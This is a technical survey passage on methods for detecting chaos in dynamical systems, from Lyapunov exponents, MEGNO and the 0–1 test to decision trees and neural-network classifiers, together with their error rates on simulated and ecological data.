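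The follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), found that a small correction to GraphCast's weights, with the starting state unchanged, improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state. Adjusting both together, but accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. Much of the original adjustment therefore probably corrected errors in GraphCast rather than in the measured state of the atmosphere, which weakens the case that weather is predictable a month ahead.

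## How tests for chaos work

Selz and Craig could measure how fast small weather differences grow because they could run ICON, a physics-based model, from slightly different starting states. Forecasters who need a learned ODE model often don't have the system's equations, so their choice of test depends on what they know about the system. Sometimes counting the variables is enough. If they have the equations, they can measure the growth of small errors directly on a computer. If they have only a recording, they have to infer this growth from similar stretches of the data or look for other signs of chaos.

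### Counting the variables

A smooth autonomous ODE, whose right-hand side depends only on the state and not on time, needs at least three variables to be chaotic. With two variables, trajectories lie in a plane and cannot cross, because the state at a crossing would have two different futures. If a bounded trajectory returns close to its earlier path, that path therefore confines it. It can only spiral towards a loop, a resting state, or a set of resting states and the trajectories that join them. This is the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. The argument fails with three variables because a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path.

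Lyapunov exponents give the same minimum of three, because chaos needs at least one zero, one positive and one negative exponent. The course notes *Lyapunov exponents* prove that one exponent is zero if a trajectory stays in a bounded region without resting states, because two points on the same trajectory, one slightly ahead of the other, neither separate nor approach in the long run. The positive exponent provides the stretching, and the negative one stops a small blob of states from growing in volume forever.

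This rules out chaos in Sampson and Melchior's damped oscillator, whose two variables are position and velocity, and in their predator–prey system. The Lane–Emden equation takes slightly more work:

θ″ + (2/R) θ′ + θⁿ = 0

θ determines the gas density at the scaled radius R, which plays the role of time. Because R appears explicitly, the equation isn't autonomous, and treating R as another variable would give three. But one can define u = −Rθⁿ/θ′ and v = −Rθ′/θ and use s = ln R as the new time. Inside the ball, the equation then becomes

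du/ds = u(3 − u − nv)

dv/ds = v(u + v − 1)

This is an autonomous system with two variables, so it can't be chaotic either.

The three-variable minimum for chaos applies to all the variables of the real system, including any that weren't measured. A recording of x alone from the Lorenz system still comes from a chaotic system with three variables. Periodic forcing adds time as a variable, so a driven oscillator can be chaotic with only a position and a velocity. The minimum doesn't apply to maps, since the logistic map can be chaotic with one variable. It does apply to learned ODEs, so a latent ODE model with two hidden variables and no time input cannot have chaotic hidden dynamics, whatever its training data. A system with three or more variables may or may not be chaotic, so most systems need another test.

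### Two nearby trajectories

If the equations are available, the most direct test runs them from two almost identical starting states.

1. Run the equations until the trajectory has settled onto its attractor, and discard this stretch.
2. Start a second trajectory at a tiny distance d₀ from the first.
3. Run both for a short interval h, and record the new distance d.
4. Move the second trajectory back to distance d₀ from the first, keeping the direction of the gap, and return to step 3.

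After N intervals, the estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent is

λ ≈ (1/(N·h)) · Σ ln(dₖ/d₀), summed over the N intervals

Suppose d₀ is 10⁻⁸ in the Lorenz system and the gap grows by factors of 4.1, 1.2, 3.0, 2.2 and 2.9 over five intervals of one time unit each. The logarithms of these factors add up to 4.55, and dividing by the five time units gives an estimate of 0.91. Each logarithm is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. These exponents vary a lot, so the test needs many intervals.

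Without step 4, the gap would reach a size of 10 after about 23 time units and then stop growing, so a longer run would only lower the average. *Fidelity and Reversibility in the Restricted Three Body Problem* (2014) explains that the result is the same for all initial directions of the gap except a negligible set, because the gap soon lines up with the direction of fastest growth.

The choice of d₀ matters because if it is too large, the gap no longer behaves like an infinitely small one, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp it. Rein and Tamayo (2016), in *Second-order variational equations for N-body simulations*, measured this trade-off on a related problem. They used a slightly shifted copy of a simulated planetary system to calculate how a fit to data would change with a planet's orbit. The best shift was about 10⁻⁸, and even then the answer was accurate only to about one part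 in ten million. The best shift differs between problems.

The variational equations avoid the choice. They describe an infinitely small gap δ directly:

dδ/dt = J δ

where J is the Jacobian at the current state. For the Lorenz system, with δ = (a, b, c), this means solving three more equations alongside the original ones:

da/dt = σ(b − a)

db/dt = (ρ − z)a − b − xc

dc/dt = ya + xb − βc

These equations are linear in δ, so doubling δ doubles all its later values, and the program can rescale δ at any time without affecting the result. To find all three exponents, the program follows three gaps and makes them perpendicular again at each rescaling, because otherwise they would all line up with the direction of fastest growth.

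*Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software*, a web page with a program for this calculation, gives 0.90563, 0 and −14.57219 for the usual Lorenz settings. These should add up to the rate at which volumes change, which is exactly −(σ + 1 + β) for this system, and both are about −13.67. Checking the sum takes almost no effort and catches many programming mistakes.

For a map with one variable, J is the slope, and the exponent is the long-run average of ln |slope|. The logistic map has slope r(1 − 2x). At r = 3.5 it cycles through 0.383, 0.827, 0.501 and 0.875, where the slopes are 0.82, −2.29, −0.006 and −2.62. The product of these slopes has magnitude 0.0305, so a small error shrinks to about 3% of its size every four steps, and the exponent is ln(0.0305)/4, or −0.87. At r = 4 the map is chaotic, and its exponent is ln 2, or 0.69, the same as for the doubling map. These two cases are useful for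 checking other tests because the right answer is known.

Even with exact equations, a simulation can be too short to reveal chaos. Romero-Bastida, Olivares-Robles and Braun (2009), in *Probing Hamiltonian dynamics by means of the 0-1 test for chaos*, simulated a ring of 32 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. At low energy, the estimated Lyapunov exponent fell towards zero, as it would for regular motion, until about time 10 million. Shortly afterwards it levelled off at a positive value. The system had spent all that time in a nearly regular region before escaping into a chaotic one, and the earlier estimates showed no sign that it would.

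### Fast indicators and planetary orbits

Astronomers often need to test thousands of possible orbits, whose Lyapunov exponents are very small if they are positive at all. Regular orbits are hard to tell from weakly chaotic ones because neighbouring regular orbits also separate, though only in proportion to time, as two planets with slightly different years drift apart. After a time t, the estimated exponent of a regular orbit is roughly ln(t)/t. At t = 1,000 this is 0.007, which is larger than the true exponent of a chaotic orbit with λ = 0.005.

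An indicator called MEGNO, the mean exponential growth factor of nearby orbits, deals with this by giving later growth more weight. *On the Numerical Computability of Asteroidal Lyapunov Times* (2009) gives the formula

Y(t) = (2/t) ∫ s · δ′(s)/δ(s) ds, from 0 to t

where δ is now the length of the gap from the variational equations. If the gap grows exponentially, δ′/δ equals λ and the integral is λt²/2, so Y = λt and keeps rising. If the gap grows in proportion to time, δ′/δ is about 1/s, the integral is t, and Y approaches 2. In the example above, the chaotic orbit would have Y = 5 at t = 1,000 and the regular one about 2.

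Researchers usually average Y over the run, which removes its oscillations. For chaotic orbits, the average rises at half the rate, λ/2, as *Mechanic* (2014) notes. The Lyapunov time is then about T/(2 × MEGNO) for a run of length T. *The dynamical structure of the Earth co-orbital region* (2026) uses this formula for asteroids that share Earth's orbit. It reports MEGNO values for 200,000 simulated asteroids after 1,000 years, so a value of 10 would mean a Lyapunov time of 50 years.

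Astronomers use MEGNO to rule out orbits that fit the observations but would not last. *Two warm Earth-sized exoplanets and an Earth-sized candidate* (2025) counts a simulated version of the system TOI-2267 as unstable if its MEGNO is above 2.1. It also maps MEGNO over a 150 by 150 grid, varying how elongated each of the two planets' orbits is. For the giant planets of PDS 70, *On The Orbital Evolution of Multiple Wide Super-Jupiters* (2025) requires a MEGNO between 1.95 and 2.05 after 100 million years, and treats this as enough to judge stability over 1 to 10 billion years.

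That last step seems optimistic. If the Lyapunov time were 200 million years, λt would reach only 0.5 by the end of the run, too little to stand out from the regular value of 2, but 10 billion years would span 50 Lyapunov times. Chaos also does not imply instability. Rein and Tamayo note that the solar system is chaotic, yet its planets have kept roughly the same orbits for billions of years.

The value of 2 is a benchmark for systems without friction. In a system with friction, if neighbouring trajectories converge on a resting state, Y falls below zero and keeps falling. If they settle onto an attracting cycle, the gap between them stops growing and Y approaches 0. For a system like the Lorenz system, the test for chaos is therefore whether Y rises steadily, rather than how it compares with 2.

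### The Lorenz system as ρ increases

A parameter sweep repeats the test at many parameter values. The table shows results for the Lorenz system as ρ increases, with σ and β at their usual values. For values of ρ at which the system comes to rest, the largest Lyapunov exponent can be calculated from the Jacobian at the resting state, without a simulation.

| ρ | Long-run behaviour | Largest exponent |
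|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All motion dies out | −0.48 |
| 10 | Settles to steady convection | −0.60 |
| 20 | May move irregularly for a while, then settles | −0.15 |
| 24.5 | Settles or stays chaotic, depending on the start | −0.007 or positive |
| 28 | Chaotic from almost every start | 0.906 |
| 350 | Repeats a loop | 0 |

For ρ up to 28, the Lorenz system's behaviour changes at 1, 13.926, 24.06 and 24.74 (Cantisán, Seoane and Sanjuán, 2020, *Transient dynamics of the Lorenz system with a parameter drift*). Above 13.926, some trajectories move irregularly before they settle, which is called transient chaos. They start near a set of chaotic trajectories that doesn't attract nearby trajectories until ρ reaches 24.06.

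Transient chaos can cause a false positive in the two-trajectory test. At ρ = 20, a run that stops during the transient gives a positive exponent, while a long run gives −0.15. The transient lasts longer as ρ approaches 24.06, and *Mitigating long transient time in deterministic systems by resetting* (2020) describes the increase as a power law. Just below that threshold, a run of practical length might end before the transient does. The false positive may not be a serious mistake for a forecaster, because errors grow exponentially during the transient, and a forecast that falls within it has a short horizon even if the trajectory later settles.

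For ρ between 24.06 and 24.74, a single run is not enough because the outcome depends on the starting point. Cantisán and colleagues ran the system at ρ = 24.5 from 100,000 points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 30. About 20% settled into steady convection, split almost equally between its two directions of rotation, and the rest stayed chaotic. The runs that settle do so slowly near the end. The remaining oscillation decays at a rate of 0.007, taking about 140 time units to shrink by a factor of 2.7, so its exponent is hard to distinguish from zero.

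The result is much safer at ρ = 28. *Kneadings, Symbolic Dynamics and Painting Lorenz Chaos. A Tutorial* (2012) notes that the attractor contains no stable orbits for ρ from 24.74 to about 31, so a small error in ρ cannot turn the motion into a repeating cycle. Such an error can do so at higher values. Between 180.3 and 181.3, for example, the system passes through periodic motion, ordinary chaos and what Tempelman and Khasawneh call partially predictable chaos in *A Look into Chaos Detection through Topological Data Analysis* (2019). In partially predictable chaos, two nearby trajectories separate exponentially at first, but both stay close to the same closed braid, so they remain correlated long after the usual prediction horizon. A positive Lyapunov exponent would be correct in that case, but it would make the system look less predictable than it is.

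### Rebuilding the state from a recording

A recording usually contains only one or two of the variables. Delay embedding makes up for the missing ones with earlier values of the same measurement. From a recording x(t), the forecaster builds the vector

(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − (m − 1)τ))

with m entries and a delay τ. A photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two photographs taken shortly after each other do. Takens's theorem generalises this. Without noise, and for almost any measured variable, the vector determines the full state if m is more than twice the dimension of the attractor. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so m = 5 is enough, and 3 often works.

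A very short delay makes the entries nearly equal, and a very long one makes them almost unrelated in a chaotic system, so the choice matters in practice even though any delay works in theory. A common choice is the delay at the first minimum of the mutual information between x(t) and x(t − τ), which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other. In a Lorenz example at ρ = 30, *On the Implementation of the 0–1 Test for Chaos* (Gottwald and Melbourne, 2009) used this rule to find a delay of 0.17 time units, about a quarter of an oscillation. To choose m, one can increase it until adding another entry no longer moves neighbouring points far apart. Dhadphale and colleagues built the state of their gas combustor this way.

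### Estimating the exponent from neighbours

With a rebuilt state, one can imitate the two-trajectory test using a single recorded trajectory. A trajectory on an attractor keeps coming back close to places it has already visited, so two passes near the same place at different times serve as the two nearby trajectories.

Wolf's method follows the original test most closely. It picks a neighbour of the current state, follows both stretches of the recording until they are too far apart, and records how much the distance between them grew. It then switches to a closer neighbour in roughly the same direction. This switch replaces the original test's rescaling, because a recorded trajectory can't be moved. Its weakness is that it assumes exponential growth, so it also gives a positive exponent for purely random recordings, where neighbours move apart too.

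The methods of Rosenstein and Kantz let the user check for exponential growth. In Rosenstein's version, every state zᵢ gets one nearest neighbour zⱼ from a different pass, and the average logarithm of their distance k steps later is

S(k) = average over i of ln |zᵢ₊ₖ − zⱼ₊ₖ|

If errors grow exponentially, a plot of S against time has a straight section with slope λ. Kantz's version averages the distances to all neighbours within a chosen radius before taking the logarithm, which makes the result less sensitive to individual points. The neighbours must come from different passes, because consecutive points on the same pass stay close together simply by being close in time.

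For regular motion the plot is nearly flat. For random noise it jumps in the first few steps and then levels off, without a straight stretch. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Chaotic Data* plots such curves for four chaotic recordings of 4,000 points, including one from a laser, using several values of m, the number of delays. If the growth is real, the curves should run parallel once m is large enough.

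The straight stretch may be short. If typical neighbours in a Lorenz recording start 0.5 apart and the distance levels off near 10, the stretch lasts ln(20)/0.9, or 3.3 time units, where 0.9 is the system's Lyapunov exponent. Noise that raises the starting distance to 2 shortens the stretch to 1.8 time units. Finding closer neighbours takes more data. To have one within 1% of the attractor's width, a forecaster needs roughly 100^d points, where d is the attractor's dimension. That is about 13,000 points for the Lorenz system and a trillion for an attractor of dimension 6.

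Jacobian-based methods fit, at each state, the matrix that best maps the offsets of neighbouring states to their offsets one step later. For a map with one variable, this matrix is a slope. At r = 4, the logistic map takes 0.29 to 0.8236 and 0.31 to 0.8556, so the estimated slope at 0.3 is 0.032/0.02 = 1.6, which is the exact value. Multiplying the fitted matrices along the recording, as the variational equations do for known equations, gives one exponent for each entry in the embedding, even when the system has fewer. A five-entry embedding of the Lorenz system therefore returns two artefacts along with the three true exponents. Noise strongly affects the fitted derivatives, and Gottwald and Melbourne report that their own test clearly outperforms these methods on noisy data. Ko and colleagues' neighbourhood method for training learned ODE models uses the same information in the loss.

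### Order patterns, recurrences and surrogate data

Other tests look for regularity in a recording without estimating an exponent. Permutation entropy uses only the order of successive values. One slides a window of m values along the recording, notes which is smallest, second smallest and so on, and counts how often each of the m! possible orders occurs. If order i has the share pᵢ, the entropy is

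H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Dividing by its largest possible value, ln(m!), gives a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the exact values for the logistic map.

| Values in the window | Possible orders | r = 3.5: orders, entropy | r = 4: orders, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4, 0.77 | 5, 0.83 |
| 4 | 24 | 4, 0.44 | 12, 0.74 |

The cycle and the chaos are nearly indistinguishable in windows of three values but clearly different in windows of four, because a four-step cycle never has more than four orders, however long the window. In completely random data, every order occurs equally often and the entropy is 1. Some orders never occur in the chaotic data, which also distinguishes it from noise. At r = 4, for example, the map's values never fall twice in a row. No single entropy value marks the border of chaos, so the measure is better at detecting that a system has changed than at classifying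 a single recording.

Recurrence quantification starts from a grid with time on both axes. The cell (i, j) is black if the states at times i and j are closer than a threshold. A repeating cycle produces long, evenly spaced diagonal lines, because two states that match keep matching. In a chaotic system the diagonals are broken because nearby states separate. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.9, two Lorenz states that start 0.1 apart stay within a threshold of 1 for about ln(10)/0.9, or 2.6 time units, so a typical diagonal is about that long. Random data give mostly isolated dots. Common summaries are the share of black cells on diagonals, called determinism, and the length of the longest diagonal, which shrinks as the Lyapunov exponent rises.

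A surrogate data test checks only whether a recording could come from a linear system with random input, which can look as irregular as chaos. A program splits the recording into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The resulting surrogate keeps the strength of each frequency but loses any nonlinear relationship between values. The forecaster then calculates a statistic, such as the error of a nearest-neighbour forecast, for the recording and for 19 surrogates. If the recording did come from a linear system with random input, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest error.

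Ruling out linear randomness doesn't establish chaos, because a nonlinear cycle with some noise would also differ from its surrogates. Noise titration, a method for short, noisy recordings, has the same problem. It fits a linear and a polynomial model to the recording and checks whether the polynomial predicts significantly better. If so, it adds increasing amounts of white noise until the advantage disappears, and the amount needed measures the strength of the chaos. *Chaotic Signatures of Heart Rate Variability and Its Power Spectrum* applies this method to heartbeats and treats a positive result as sufficient proof of chaos. That seems too strong, since the comparison rules out only a linear random process.

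### The 0–1 test

Gottwald and Melbourne's 0–1 test needs neither equations nor an embedding. It takes a recording φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(N) and returns a number K, which is near 0 for regular motion and near 1 for chaos. One first chooses a frequency c and calculates two running sums:

p(n) = Σ φ(j) cos(jc), for j from 1 to n

q(n) = Σ φ(j) sin(jc), for j from 1 to n

The sums trace a walk in a plane. At step j, the walker moves a distance φ(j) and then turns by the angle c. If the recording is regular, the steps cancel out over time and the walker stays in a bounded area. If the recording is chaotic, the steps behave as if partly random, and the walker drifts away like a speck of dust in water.

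The mean-square displacement measures the drift. It is the average squared distance between the walker's positions n steps apart:

M(n) = average over j of [p(j + n) − p(j)]² + [q(j + n) − q(j)]²

Gottwald and Melbourne calculate it for n up to N/10, so that each average includes many pairs. They then subtract an oscillation that comes only from the average value φ̄ of the recording:

D(n) = M(n) − φ̄² · (1 − cos nc)/(1 − cos c)

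For chaotic motion D grows in proportion to n, and for regular motion it stays bounded. The statistic for this frequency is the correlation between D and n:

K_c = cov(n, D) / √(var(n) · var(D))

The test gives the wrong answer for regular motion when c matches a frequency in the recording, because the walker's turns stay in step with the signal and it moves away in a straight line. Gottwald and Melbourne therefore repeat the calculation for 100 random values of c between π/5 and 4π/5 and take the median as K.

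The logistic map allows an exact check, assuming an infinitely long recording and c = 1. At r = 3.5, each round of the four-step cycle adds the same small path, turned by an angle of 4c from the one before. The turned copies cancel, and D(n) never exceeds 0.07. The copies line up and carry the walker away only if 4c is a whole number of full turns, as at c = π/2. At r = 4, successive values of x are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1/8, so D(n) = n/8 for every c. D therefore rises in a straight line, reaching 25 after 200 steps, and K is 1.

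In a companion paper, *On the Validity of the 0-1 Test for Chaos*, Gottwald and Melbourne prove that the test gives the right answer for the logistic map at all values of r except a set of total length zero. For other systems, the proof for the chaotic case requires conditions such as that correlations between values fade exponentially as the time between them grows. Strongly chaotic systems often meet these conditions, but a forecaster with only a recording can't be sure that the system does.

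The test is sensitive to noise because independent measurement errors also make the walker drift. Errors with variance s² add s²n to D after n steps. If the recording at r = 3.5 has errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a quarter of the signal's own variation, they add 0.5 to D after 200 steps. This is seven times the cycle's maximum contribution, so K is close to 1 even though the system isn't chaotic.

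Gottwald and Melbourne suggest adding the oscillating term α · φ̄² · sin(√2 n) to D to hide slow growth. With α = 2.5, the value they use in an example, K would drop to about 0.2 for the noisy cycle and stay near 1 at r = 4. But the term also hides weak chaos, a trade-off they think no test can avoid. Tempelman and Khasawneh instead turn plots of p against q into grey-scale images and measure their shape, because regular motion usually fills a ring and chaotic motion usually forms an irregular cloud.

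### What the recording must be like

Each of these tests works only if the recording meets certain conditions.

| Test | Noise | Length | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, Rosenstein, Kantz | Well below the distances over which errors grow | Many close returns to the same places | Several points per circuit, and a suitable delay |
| Jacobian-based exponents | Well below the distance to the neighbours | More neighbours around every state than the embedding has entries | Steps short enough for a linear fit |
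| Permutation entropy | Too small to reorder successive values | Many times m! points | Far enough apart that values don't merely rise or fall |
| Recurrence quantification | Below the threshold | Much longer than the longest diagonal | Dense enough to follow a diagonal |
| Surrogate data | Can be large, but hides weak nonlinearity | Enough to estimate the frequencies | Evenly spaced for the usual method |
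| 0–1 test | Low, or the artificial oscillation is needed | Usually thousands of points, more for weak chaos | Not too dense, or chaos can look regular |

These tests all assume stationarity, meaning that the rules of the system don't change during the recording. In an example where the rules do change, Cantisán and colleagues started the Lorenz system in its chaotic state at ρ = 24.5 and lowered ρ by 0.001 per time unit. The chaotic attractor disappears at 24.06, but the motion stayed chaotic until ρ had fallen to 23.3, about 760 time units later. A test on that stretch would correctly find exponential error growth, but a forecaster who concluded that the system would remain chaotic at ρ = 23.3 would be wrong, because every trajectory there eventually settles.

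Noise can also change the motion itself, not just blur the measurements. *Research on the Threshold Determination Method of the Duffing Chaotic System* describes a driven oscillator that is periodic when the random force on it has a variance of 0.001 but chaotic when the variance is 0.04. Raising the strength of the regular driving force from 0.826 to 0.827 makes it periodic again. Filtering the recording would not help, because the noise is part of the system. With the equations, one can simulate two trajectories under the same random force and see whether they separate. A recording contains only one trajectory, so the growth of a small error is mixed up with the effect of different random forces at different times.

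## How often tests for chaos are wrong

A test for chaos can miss chaos that is present (a false negative) or report chaos that is absent (a false positive). A false negative is usually more dangerous for a forecaster, who may then trust a long forecast that is unreliable. Researchers measure both error rates on simulated systems, where they know the right answer. The rates depend heavily on the length and noise level of the recordings. One program that is almost perfect on many clean recordings of 10,000 points misses most chaotic systems when the recordings are short and noisy.

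### A decision tree for noisy recordings

*A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* (Toker, Sommer and D’Esposito, 2020) describes that program, the Chaos Decision Tree, which combines several existing tests. It classifies a system as random, periodic or chaotic from a single recording, in four steps.

1. Test for randomness. The program calculates the permutation entropy in windows of eight values and compares it with that of two kinds of surrogate data. One kind keeps the strength of each frequency, and the other shuffles the recording's cycles. If the entropy falls within the range of either kind, the program classifies the recording as random and stops.
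2. Remove noise, by averaging each value with values from similar stretches of the recording.
3. Thin out the recording if its points are too close together in time.
4. Apply a modified 0–1 test, which adds a small random term to hide slow growth. If K is above a cutoff that depends on the recording's length, the program classifies the system as chaotic, and otherwise as periodic.

The randomness test has to come first because the 0–1 test also gives values near 1 for random data.

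Toker and colleagues ran the program on 100 simulated recordings of each system at each noise level. The table shows how many it classified correctly, with noise levels as percentages of the signal's standard deviation.

| System | True type | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map, r = 4 | Chaotic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lorenz | Chaotic | 100 | 100 | 97 | 82 | 36 |
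| Rössler | Chaotic | 70 | 90 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ikeda map (light in a resonator) | Chaotic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Logistic map, r = 3.5 | Periodic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise-driven sine map | Random | 55 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 78 |

The program can fail suddenly as noise increases, as it did on the Ikeda map between 30% and 40% noise. The Lorenz, logistic and sine-map results may also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Toker and colleagues used these systems to choose the program's methods and settings. They kept the Rössler system and the Ikeda map for a later check.

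Oddly, the program did better on the Rössler system when the recording was noisier. This system circles at an almost steady rate, and its chaos appears mainly in the size of the circles. The walker in the 0–1 test may therefore drift so slowly that the motion looks periodic. Any noise left after the second step would speed up the drift, so the program may be correctly labeling the system chaotic because of the noise rather than the chaos.

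The noise-driven sine map follows a fixed, non-chaotic rule, except for a random kick about once every hundred steps. Toker and colleagues suggest that there is too little randomness for the first step to detect, but they also say the noise may make the map truly chaotic. A forecaster whose system has occasional random shocks could get the same false positive.

The program's classifications also matched those of earlier studies for all 35 recordings of real systems, but 30 of these recordings came from one electronic circuit. Toker and colleagues then tested heartbeat recordings from 15 people, some with heart disease. The program classified 13 as random, two as periodic and none as chaotic. Other researchers have found chaos in heartbeats, but some of them used noise titration, which misclassifies the noise-driven sine map as chaotic.

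### When the points are too close together

The third step deals with oversampling, which can make the 0–1 test classify a chaotic system as periodic. In Gottwald and Melbourne's version, the walker turns by at least π/5 after each step, so it completes a full turn within ten steps.

If a Lorenz recording has a point every 0.01 time units, ten steps cover 0.1 time units, a seventh of a circuit around a lobe. The recorded value changes little in that time, so the walker takes ten steps of similar length in ten evenly spaced directions and ends up almost where it began. It stays in a small area, as it would for regular motion, and K is close to 0. With a point every 0.1 time units, ten steps cover about one and a half circuits. The steps differ in length and no longer cancel, so the walker can drift.

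To detect oversampling, the program calculates

η = (highest value − lowest value) / (average change between consecutive points)

where the average ignores the direction of each change. If η is above 10, the program keeps every second point and checks again. For a sine wave of amplitude A with m points per cycle, the range is 2A and the average change is about 4A/m, so η is about m/2. Thinning therefore starts at roughly 20 points per cycle. Noise adds to the change between consecutive points and lowers η, which can hide oversampling, so it makes sense to remove noise first.

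In *Effects of Correlated Noise on the Performance of Persistence Based Dynamic State Detection Methods*, Tempelman, Myers and colleagues (2020) thin their data further, keeping about three points per cycle of the highest frequency that contributes significantly to the signal.

This matters for learned ODE models because modellers often train them on finely sampled data. Park and colleagues' Lorenz data, for example, had a point every 0.01 time units, or about 70 per circuit. A forecaster who ran the 0–1 test directly on such data might wrongly conclude that the Lorenz system is periodic. Forecasters can avoid this by thinning a copy of the data for the test and keeping the full data for training. But if they thin the data so much that the points are much farther apart than the Lyapunov time, consecutive values look unrelated and the recording seems random.

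### Short records of wild populations

Ecologists rarely have thousands of data points. Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, tried six tests for chaos on time series simulated from 37 random, periodic and chaotic models. The series had lengths and noise levels typical of ecology. They then applied the three most reliable tests to 172 real population records of 30 to 197 points.

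| Test | Chaotic series missed | False positives | Real series classified as chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based exponent | 29% | 4% | 34% |
| Recurrence quantification | 37% | 13% | 41% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% | 51% |
| Rosenstein's direct exponent | 8% | 66% | – |
| Horizontal visibility graph | 62% | 10% | – |
| Chaos Decision Tree | 73% | 2% | – |

(A horizontal visibility graph links two points of a recording if every value between them is lower than both.)

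Rosenstein's method had so many false positives because noise also drives neighbouring states apart. The Chaos Decision Tree had many false negatives instead, possibly because of its first step. Eight values can occur in 40,320 different orders, but a series of 100 points has only 93 windows of eight. Nearly every window may therefore have a different order, in both the recording and the surrogates. Their entropies would then be almost equal, and the program would classify the series as random. Toker and colleagues found that their program was still highly accurate with 1,000 points, but most ecological records are far shorter.

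The Jacobian-based test classified 58 of the 172 populations (34%) as chaotic. When Rogers and colleagues restricted the test to predicting each count from only the previous one, the share fell to 9.9%. It was 6% or less with the standard one-variable population formulas used in earlier surveys. A one-variable model treats the influence of predators, prey and competitors as noise, which probably explains why earlier surveys found so little chaos.

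Record length also mattered. When Rogers and colleagues cut every chaotic series to its last 30 points, the test no longer detected chaos in 42% of them. It detected chaos in 58% of series with at least 70 points. Some of that increase may reflect which species have long records, since the share was 40% in a group of 30 long series without plankton.

The error rates allow a rough correction. If a share p of the populations is really chaotic, the expected share P of positive results is

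P = p · (detection rate) + (1 − p) · (false positive rate)

Solving for p gives

p = (P − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the Jacobian-based test, this is (0.337 − 0.04)/(0.71 − 0.04), or 44%. The same calculation gives 57% for recurrence quantification and 58% for permutation entropy. These figures assume that the tests err as often on real populations as on simulated ones, which nobody can check directly. Even so, they support the claim that chaos isn't rare.

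### Growth, weather and other sources of false chaos

Later work in ecology has been more cautious about positive exponents. Werner and Arndt (2025), in *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos*, counted single-celled organisms in 50 connected chambers on a chip and used Rogers and colleagues' procedure to look for chaos. The populations grew throughout the experiments, and steady exponential growth also produces a positive exponent. Werner and Arndt therefore treated a positive exponent as reliable evidence of chaos only if a nonlinear model predicted the counts better than a linear one.

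In *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment*, nearly all the estimated exponents were positive. Comparison with randomly shuffled versions of the same data ruled out most false positives and left signs of chaos in only some groups of organisms.

Real chaos may also depend on something outside the ecosystem. *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* (Occhipinti, Solidoro and colleagues, 2025) cites the team's earlier study of tens of thousands of realistic plankton models, most of which settled down or fluctuated by less than 5% without outside forcing. In the new study, a seasonal temperature cycle produced chaos only in a model whose populations already oscillated, but random temperature changes could produce chaos even without existing oscillations. These results don't contradict the high rate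 of chaos that Rogers and colleagues found in plankton, but they suggest that a learned ODE model of plankton may need temperature as an input.

When a system is randomly forced, it is less clear what a test for chaos should report. Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2003), in *Can noise induce chaos?*, point out that noise can turn a negative Lyapunov exponent positive, or a positive one negative. Without noise, the logistic map at r = 3.5 has a four-step cycle with an exponent of −0.87, mainly because one of the four values, 0.501, is close to the top of the curve, where the slope is almost zero. Random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.005 at every step move the state away from that flat spot. By a rough calculation, this raises the exponent to about −0.16, and pushes twice as large bring it close to zero. A test that reports weak chaos in such a system may have measured the growth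 of errors correctly, even though the system would be periodic without noise.

### Neural networks that classify recordings

A neural network can learn to recognise chaos from labelled examples instead of calculating a chosen statistic. The main question is whether it still works on a system unlike those in its training set. In *Classification of chaotic time series with deep learning* (2019), Boullé, Dallas and colleagues trained five networks on the logistic map and tested them on the sine-circle map, in which an angle advances by a fixed amount plus a sine term at every step.

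| Network | Accuracy on the logistic map | Accuracy on the sine-circle map |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow network | 99.5% | 64.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| Fully convolutional | 95.3% | 54.0% |
| Residual | 96.7% | 44.8% |
| Large-kernel convolutional | 98.8% | 89.8% |

Only 35% of the sine-circle series were chaotic, so answering "not chaotic" every time would have scored 65%. Four of the five networks scored no higher, although three of them had scored above 95% on the logistic map.

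Boullé and colleagues then trained the best network on the x variable of the Lorenz system and tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Its overall accuracy was 94.4%, and it correctly classified 99.8% of the chaotic series. But in one periodic regime with slow oscillations, it wrongly classified 45% of the series as chaotic, because the Lorenz x data contained no slow cycles. Training on the z variable, which does have slow cycles in some regimes, reduced this error rate to 4.4%.

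Corbetta and de Jong (2023), in *How neural networks learn to classify chaotic time series*, found a larger gap with the same kind of network. They separated out regular motion that never repeats exactly, such as a combination of two rhythms whose periods have no common multiple. After training on the logistic map, the network correctly classified 88% of the chaotic sine-circle series and 93% of the periodic ones, but only 4.5% of the regular series that never repeat. It classified the rest of these as chaotic. Overall accuracy was still about 82% because such series made up only 10% of the data, so that figure alone would not reveal the error.

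Reported accuracies for recent classifiers often exceed 95%, but many of the tests use the same system as the training data. *A Deep Learning Framework for Identifying Weakly Chaotic, Strongly Chaotic, Resonant and Non-resonant Orbits* (2025) reports over 99% at six unseen parameter settings of the map used for training. *Topological Feature Extraction of Scanty Time Series Data* (2026) also tests new parameter values, while *Minimum distance classification for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) trains and tests its chaos detector on the logistic map. By contrast, *A deep classifier of chaos and order in Hamiltonian systems* (2024) trains on a standard example in the hope that chaos looks similar in other frictionless systems. It notes that small areas of chaos within apparently regular motion remain hard to detect.

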